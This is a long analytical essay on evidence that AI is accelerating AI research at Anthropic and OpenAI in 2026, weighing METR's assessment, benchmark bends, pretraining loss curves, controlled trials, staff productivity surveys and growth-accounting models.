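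Progress continued at the faster rate after Mythos if we count the later models that Anthropic kept internal. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and then a return to the old rate. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the series contains three unreleased models that are better than any public model, and that the line becomes about twice as steep from October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times.

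A run of high scores is unlikely to be chance. One unusually large model wouldn't explain it either, although repeated increases in size might. Catching up with competitors probably explains some of the rise, because the rest of the field shows no similar bend. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes the company's own version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. But catching up doesn't easily explain internal models that are ahead of everything on the market, because a company stops catching up once it reaches the front.

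### Could the measurements create a bend?

Neither scale has a natural unit. The step from Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 12 hours, is larger than all earlier progress combined if measured in hours, but only slightly more than one doubling. The same results can therefore look like explosive growth or a nearly straight line, and nobody knows whether hours or doublings better reflect research ability. The ECI avoids hours, but the spacing of its scores depends on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

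Uneven task difficulty can affect when a trend appears to bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's 228 tasks with a method that lets difficulty for AI rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of this range between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1's was about 40 minutes. Part of the 2024 bend in the time horizon may come from this unevenness in difficulty.

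It probably isn't the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November. Both are past the easy stretch, yet the horizon doubled about every four months between them. Some comparisons also don't depend on the unit. If reasoning models take less time than other models to get from one score to another, stretching the scale between those scores can't change that.

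A more practical difficulty is that the tests have too few hard tasks. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had an error range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact. Only five of METR's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had times from people who had done them. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones, which flattens the end of the curve.

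The 80% horizon gives a partial check, because even the strongest models still fail often enough for it to be measured. Marcus made this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, against claims that Mythos had broken METR's chart. Todd noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on it or slightly below it at 80%. This suggests caution about that model's apparent leap. Other measures don't require harder tasks, and one of them, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, also shows faster improvement in 2026.

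*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

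Release dates can also mislead. If a company starts holding its best models back for six months instead of two, the public record will show a slowdown even if research continues at the same pace. Plotting models by the date they were completed internally avoids this, but outsiders usually can't do it. METR could do it for Anthropic only because it had access to the company's data, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

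### Does real work show slower growth than the benchmarks?

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that all of them can be scored automatically, that none involve other people or agents, and that mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. He also objects that the data on how long humans take to complete the tasks come from a small and biased sample. A steep trend on these tasks need not mean that AI is becoming useful for research at the same rate.

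Naam tested this in November 2026 with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert capability scores into METR horizons were 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one. He also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

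Much of the difference in level may come from who set the times. METR's contractors are new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers. A tenfold difference would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold, and messier work could plausibly account for the rest.

Growth matters more for detecting acceleration. According to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the success rates of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. A curve like METR's, fitted to the two points for each month, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. The horizon therefore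 doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trends, but not drastically.

The 80% horizon barely moved on the same curves, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. This calculation is rough, because each curve has only two points and the 80% level is far outside the range they cover. But it shows how Naam can be right about reliable work while OpenAI's agents improve quickly on long tasks.

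Uneven AI abilities would produce this pattern. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models. As long as agents fail at most jobs of one kind, their average across all kinds can hardly reach 80%, even on short tasks and even if they improve a lot elsewhere. This matters for research automation because a person must still check or redo the failures.

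OpenAI's figures, unlike benchmarks, depend on which jobs its staff choose to give the agents, and the company warns that those choices may have changed as the models improved. Success rates would understate the improvement if staff handed over harder jobs, and overstate it if they learned which jobs to avoid. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show growth. Naam has good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the length of the tasks people can expect AI to complete successfully. He has weaker evidence that real-world progress is much slower, because it comes from one company, four months and one success threshold.

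### A bend does not identify its cause

Epoch AI has suggested watching for accelerating capability scores to detect AI systems that automate AI research and improve themselves. But acceleration alone is not enough to identify such systems. The rate of progress on the ECI nearly doubled in 2024, when GPT-4o's time horizon was about 6 minutes. AI systems of that kind could not have been doing most of the research. More likely, progress sped up because people had found better ways to train models and were putting more computing power into them.

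A large bend is therefore quite possible even if tools are only amplifying human progress, which makes it weaker evidence of automation. How long the faster rate lasts is more informative. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November results on checkable tasks do not yet show that slowdown. The public ECI also does not show the second acceleration we would expect if automation were already speeding up the whole field.

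The second bend so far, in Anthropic's internal models, began in late 2025, when AI was already writing much more of the company's code. That timing makes AI help a more plausible cause than it was in 2024, but Anthropic's computing power, staff and training data were growing in the same months and could also explain the bend.

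## How much of the speed-up is due to AI rather than computing power, hiring or data?

The usual way to divide a speed-up among its causes comes from growth accounting in economics. An analyst measures how much each input has grown, estimates how much that growth should have sped up progress, and examines what remains unexplained. In an AI company the main inputs are computing power, staff and data, so any contribution from AI itself would be part of the remainder.

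Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capabilities index and now gain 19. An analyst estimates from the company's records that extra hiring added 1 point to the yearly rate and better training data added 0.8. That leaves 7.2 of the 9 extra points, or 80%, which the analyst credits to AI. But the remainder also includes the effects of anything nobody measured and any errors in the other estimates. If hiring added 3 points rather than 1, AI's share falls to 58%.

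Growth in computing power can explain much of a company's progress without explaining any of its acceleration. Companies multiply their computing power every year, and the index has risen in a roughly straight line while they did so. Growth at the usual pace therefore helps explain the usual 10 points, but computing power could explain a rise to 19 only if it grew faster than usual.

Causes also multiply one another's effects. If better hardware for experiments would multiply the pace of research by 1.4 on its own, and AI assistance would do the same, the two together might multiply it by 1.96. Removing either one would lower the pace from 1.96 to 1.4 times the original, eliminating 58% of the increase. The two causes' shares would then add up to more than 100%, so any single percentage for AI depends on how the analyst divides the joint effect.

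### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders seldom have the data for such an exercise. METR staff had much of it for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November after having access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. The list of what they saw, quoted by Zvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, headcount, records crediting progress to particular employees, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and did some of the analysis, so METR depended partly on the company it was assessing. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

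METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the AECI since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours says that METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and with some models left out. Nearly every version gave a factor of about 2.

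METR's overall judgement is also that progress on well-specified tasks is about 2 times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that takes in other evidence, although some summaries present it as a confidence interval. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes statistical uncertainty in the index trend.

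METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably to make up the difference. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling, but still disagreed among themselves.

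### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Computing power could still have contributed in other ways, because researchers also need it for experiments and for running AI agents. In the spring, Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, which pays for many chips. When a company buys more AI labour by running more agents, part of the speed-up that an analyst credits to AI is due to the extra computing power.

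Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but according to Rodriguez's account of the findings, they can't explain why it has lasted. The idea production function gives this argument some support, because one-off boosts fade in it. If research effort triples every year, less than a fifth of a boost from October 2025 would remain a year later. But a series of boosts could still keep the rate up, and hiring could provide one at a company that takes on people every month.

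Part of the evidence for AI is the timing of the bend, which came at about the time when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Anthropic's own figures, as Rodriguez reports them, show Claude doing almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet make many fully autonomous contributions. (METR treats the large gains that staff report in informal polls as very weak evidence.)

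METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but it also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had reached a similar view of the jump at Claude Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*.

In METR's account, then, other causes raised the pace at first, and AI took over as their effects faded. This is plausible, since the models improved a lot during the year. But it is harder to check than a single cause acting throughout, because AI's contribution has to grow at about the right time to replace the earlier ones. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't examine how METR separated AI's contribution from the other causes.

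### What an 80% share would mean

In the example above, the rate rose from 10 to 19 points a year, and AI accounted for 7.2 of the 9 extra points. Without AI the rate would have been 11.8, so AI multiplied the speed by 19/11.8, or about 1.6. These figures therefore don't show that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.9 times as fast.

The table repeats the calculation for other values. A total speed-up of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR, and 1.4 is a lower reading of the index that the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed.

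| Total speed-up | AI causes 50% of the rise | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

These factors hold only if AI contributed nothing to the old rate. If it already supplied half a point of the original 10, the rate without any AI would be 11.3 and AI's factor would be 1.7.

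Another way to estimate AI's effect is to start with the work of individual researchers. In its July note inferring uplift from merged code, METR (2026) supposes that a researcher spent half the time coding before AI. Under a standard production function (Cobb-Douglas, in which each input has a fixed exponent), eight times as much code of the same quality then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Overall progress rises by less. If Todd's conversion of a 1.6-fold uplift into 1.2-fold progress reflects a fixed exponent (1.6^0.39 ≈ 1.2), an uplift of 2.83 would make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

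That is close to 1.6, but the agreement is weak evidence. Todd's conversion was a rough guess, and eight times as much code is probably not eight times as useful. Other estimates were lower. In the spring, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, which is only a 1.2-fold gain in progress by the same conversion. If AI's factor did reach 1.6 by October, either AI became much more useful over the summer or one of these estimates is far off.

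### Reasons the estimate may be wrong

Ord's objection is based on the size of Mythos. A much larger training run usually brings a one-off jump, and after allowing for this, he finds that the index shows progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. If he is right, the 80% share doesn't describe the whole year, because even if AI caused all of the remaining acceleration, it would account for only 0.4 of the total rise of 0.9, or 44%. METR's finding about computing power doesn't directly answer Ord, because a company whose computing power grows steadily can still get a jump by putting more of it into one model.

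Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR does say the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reason to think METR's judgement is better informed than Ord's, but outsiders cannot check that evidence.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have been catching up with other companies, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli looked into this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

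METR gives other reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration or AI's part in it. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. If the normal rate in the example were 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise to 19 would be a factor of 1.6, before attributing any of it to causes other than AI.

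METR also sees reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AI is still taking over more research tasks. The index has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not accelerated much even though AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions.

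#### The search for bottlenecks

METR looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within 12 months, including limits on algorithmic progress, data, and computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the result.

The search is relevant to what caused the speed-up as well as to the future. If a shortage of computing power for experiments had been holding research back, extra AI labour would have done little to speed it up. There appears to have been no such shortage, which makes it more believable that AI caused a large share of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

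#### How much the redactions matter

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR publish its overall conclusions freely, disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings relied on that material, which they did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

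The full report might not have settled how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. But with the full report, other analysts could have tried to estimate for themselves how much each cause contributed, as Ord did with the index.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought it hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

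### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has committed to putting stronger safeguards in place before its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, the company would monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development and make its models harder to steal.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. This was partly because the report's argument missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

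In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR later used Anthropic's private numbers to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. Few readers of the public report would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

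Whether 1.97 or 1.9 counts as reaching the threshold of 2 depends on the comparison. METR's best guess is that Anthropic is at about the threshold compared with its own past, but the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could be on either side. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, Anthropic is progressing only 1.6 times as fast as it would today without AI. At that share, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate for AI to double what Anthropic would achieve without it.

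Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read Anthropic's policy alongside the assessment and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then reached the same conclusion. Rodriguez reports that, according to a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic based this conclusion on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

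McCandlish had also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position against the threshold. The filing includes the company's position but not how it divides the speed-up among its causes. Legal limits on what a newly listed company can publish may make a fuller answer difficult until Anthropic's quiet period ends on 14 December.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

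On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model learns from a huge body of text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

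GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. At a loss of 0.91, a model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is about 2.5, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. At 0.76, the perplexity is about 2.1.

In its note *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would lead one to expect the opposite. A simple version is

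*L* = *E* + *k*·*C*^(−α)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is computing power, and *k* and α are constants. *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. If computing power grows by the same factor each year, the gap between *L* and *E* shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly improvement gets smaller. A much faster fall requires either a much faster expansion of computing power or better algorithms and data.

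The comparison period makes the change look larger. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mainly from work after pretraining, including the move to reasoning models. A factor of seven over such slow improvement could simply mean that the company had returned to improving its base models.

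In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. But he reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He also thinks AI might produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics.

#### Doubts about the curve

Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but accepts it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on.

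OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. The change might have distorted the earlier part of the record, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for it. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token would be harder to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would show a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. That increase would hide real progress around the time of the switch and make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. But the change can't explain a steep fall in loss among models that share a tokenizer.

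The real size of the improvement depends on the unknown floor, *E*. If *E* is 0.6, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 was almost half of the loss that could be removed. If *E* is 0.3, it was about a quarter. The choice of text also matters, because adding more code to the training data would lower the loss on code without improving the model much at other things.

None of these doubts is directly relevant to OpenAI's explanation for the fall, because even a perfectly measured curve would show only how quickly the base models improved.

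### Do the companies differ in fact or in method?

METR credits AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic, while OpenAI credits it with a smaller part of its own. Much of the difference could come from what each measured. Pretraining loss doesn't capture reasoning or most other later training, as Pachocki points out, whereas the AECI tests the finished model. AI may well help more with those later stages than with base models, because it can write practice environments and check the results, while base models require large runs and years of preparation. If so, both attributions could be right, even within a single company.

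They also refer to different periods. METR's 80% is for October 2026, after AI's contribution had been growing for a year. OpenAI's footnote covers the whole acceleration of 2026 but makes an exception for the most recent models. In both accounts, AI matters more at the end than at the beginning.

Different uses of the word "automation" may account for some of the rest. When a researcher has an idea and Claude writes the code to test it, METR asks how much faster AI made the work. OpenAI might count the same result as a return on long-term research, because a person began it. Both descriptions can be right, as the example of two 1.4-fold causes showed.

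The role of computing power may differ between companies. METR rules out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the speed-up at Anthropic, while OpenAI names investment in computing power as one of the main causes of its own. Both claims may be true, since they concern different companies. If so, OpenAI's speed-up is closer to ordinary progress by people with better equipment, and METR's result should not be taken as typical of the industry.

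Neither attribution is easy to check, because OpenAI gives no figures for the separate causes and METR can't publish most of its own. A loss record from Anthropic would allow a more direct comparison. Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains such a record, though he has no inside information. Microsoft has already measured one of its base models on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer, and obtained 0.819. If Anthropic's loss had also begun to fall faster while its computing power grew no faster than before, the likely reason would be better algorithms or data, but this wouldn't show whether people or AI had produced them.

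### What forecasters expected

Many forecasters did not expect AI to speed up research this much so soon. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In a simple model that METR published in February, AI automates 99% of AI R&D in about 2032. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

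Several of them revised their views sharply in November. Greenblatt admitted being seriously wrong and said METR's assessment made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a revised forecast on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. Before the revision, the author with the shortest forecast had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives AI a 35% to 65% chance of surpassing top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

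These revisions are not independent evidence that AI caused the speed-up. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already accelerating research at one company, and Greenblatt was responding to METR. If METR is wrong about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, the same error affects both new forecasts.

Greenblatt's earlier prediction is more useful as a test because he made it before the result was known. METR's central figures imply that AI has multiplied progress by about 1.6, well outside Greenblatt's range. Ord's reading of the index, with the same 80% share, gives 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range. How badly the earlier forecast failed therefore depends largely on evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

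## Do experiments and staff reports show how much researchers gain from AI?

A randomised experiment measures AI's effect more directly than dividing up a company's speed-up, which credits AI with whatever the other causes can't explain. Researchers list the tasks they plan to do, and the experimenter randomly picks which ones they may use AI for, then compares how long the two sets take. The sets should be about equally hard on average, and a faster computer or a helpful new colleague would speed up both. The comparison therefore gives an estimate of uplift, which is how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it.

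METR has run this experiment twice with software developers, whose work resembles the engineering part of AI R&D.

### METR's two trials

Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of the first trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. When the developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025. They expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine learning specialists had predicted 38%.

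The size of the slowdown matters little now, because those models are long out of date and METR (2026) puts its confidence interval at 2% to 39%. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because they got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just finished the tasks and knew the code well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which would make them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR reported these results in February 2026 and warned against relying on them.

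The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because random assignment might bar them from using AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five, cutting the total from 100 hours to 55. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will show a saving of 10% instead of 45%.

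METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Many developers now ran several AI agents at once, working on one task while an agent finished another. Someone who completes three tasks this way in three hours could reasonably record either one hour or three hours for each task.

METR thinks the trial probably underestimated the gain. Its *Progress Report* (2026) takes the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, but the trial cannot establish by how much.

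Other designs have their own problems. An experimenter could assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and a reliable result would require a larger group. Giving everyone the same tasks prevents developers from choosing them, but the experimenter then has to guess which tasks are typical. Higher pay and shorter trials would help with recruitment. As AI improves, though, any such comparison requires more extra work, because somebody has to spend 20 hours on work that AI would finish in two.

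### What staff report about themselves

Surveying staff costs much less than running an experiment, and a company can ask about models that nobody outside has used. Anthropic's staff have reported growing gains. In an early company survey, they said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. For Claude Opus 4.6, their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output, according to figures quoted on the LessWrong page of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*.

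In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams answered a poll about Mythos Preview. The median respondent claimed about four times as much output as without any AI, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports, though the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. By autumn the figure was about 12 for the best internal model, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. (The Indian Express describes the 12 as an average and Infobae as the highest estimate.)

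In its review of the February risk report, METR objected to the small sample, framing and coarse answer options of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The spring poll was much larger, but a larger sample doesn't help if most respondents make the same mistake. METR discounted the autumn polls partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

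Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported larger gains from AI when asked about the speed of their work than when asked about its value. The survey ran between February and April and covered 349 people, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said they did tasks three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

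The difference comes largely from people changing what they do. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week and wasn't worth a week's work. Anthropic gives a larger example. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes did not save anybody four years, and they may have been worth less than four years' salary.

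Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed a gain of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. METR's own staff, who know the results of the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. The median respondent also estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. This is a reason for caution, though not a direct contradiction, because the two groups were different people with different projects.

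METR also tried to avoid relying on memory. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), it used a language model to analyze 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times across individuals. These are soft upper limits on the real gain, because the method covers only tasks that people chose to give to AI and counts all the time an engineer would have needed to build a dashboard, for example, even if the dashboard wasn't worth that much time.

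METR recommends that surveys ask about value and be given to managers or people who study productivity, who might judge more soberly than employees describing their own work.

### Why a fourfold gain need not mean fourfold progress

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt replaces the vague word "productive" with a measure called serial labour acceleration. Suppose a company could either keep its AI or give it up in exchange for having all its technical employees work *X* times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The company's serial labour acceleration is the value of *X* at which it would be indifferent between the two.

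This differs from having *X* times as many employees, which would be worth less because people duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. It also differs from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt guessed that people might say it would have taken 3 to 20 times as long, when the serial speed-up of engineering was about 1.6. People could honestly give those higher figures because they had already moved towards tasks where AI helps most.

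Greenblatt's best guess for the serial acceleration of all technical work at Anthropic was about 1.55 in April, far below the 4 in the poll. But even a true 4 would not have made AI progress four times as fast. With computing power for experiments unchanged, Greenblatt's estimate amounts to

*P* = 1/3 + (2/3)·*L*^0.55

where *L* is serial labour acceleration and *P* is the resulting pace of progress relative to the pace without AI. One third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. The other two thirds come from better algorithms, and there the exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If *L* is 4, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast.

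Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much this matters.

| Serial labour acceleration | Progress if the exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The same reasoning may reconcile two estimates from Anthropic. In February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, while the median staff answer for Opus 4.6 was that it doubled individual productivity. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling individual productivity would speed up progress by about 15%.

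The conversion also makes it hard to check the polls against a company's overall pace. METR's central figures imply that Anthropic's progress is about 1.6 times as fast with AI. With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, this requires a serial acceleration of only 3.2, so the autumn answer of 12 would be far too high. But Anthropic suggested in the spring that doubling its rate of progress would take about ten times the uplift it then observed, or an uplift of roughly 40. To match that, the exponent in Greenblatt's formula must be about 0.25, and a gain of 12 then also makes progress 1.6 times as fast. The same overall speed-up is therefore consistent with individual gains of 3 or of 12. Greenblatt thought the figure of 40 implausible and put the requirement nearer 5.

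### From eight times the code to a twofold gain

Code can be counted without relying on anyone's memory. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, and by the second quarter of 2026 the figure was eight times as high. Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code by May. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa tries to estimate the true gain, though the conclusion is Kwa's own and some colleagues dispute it.

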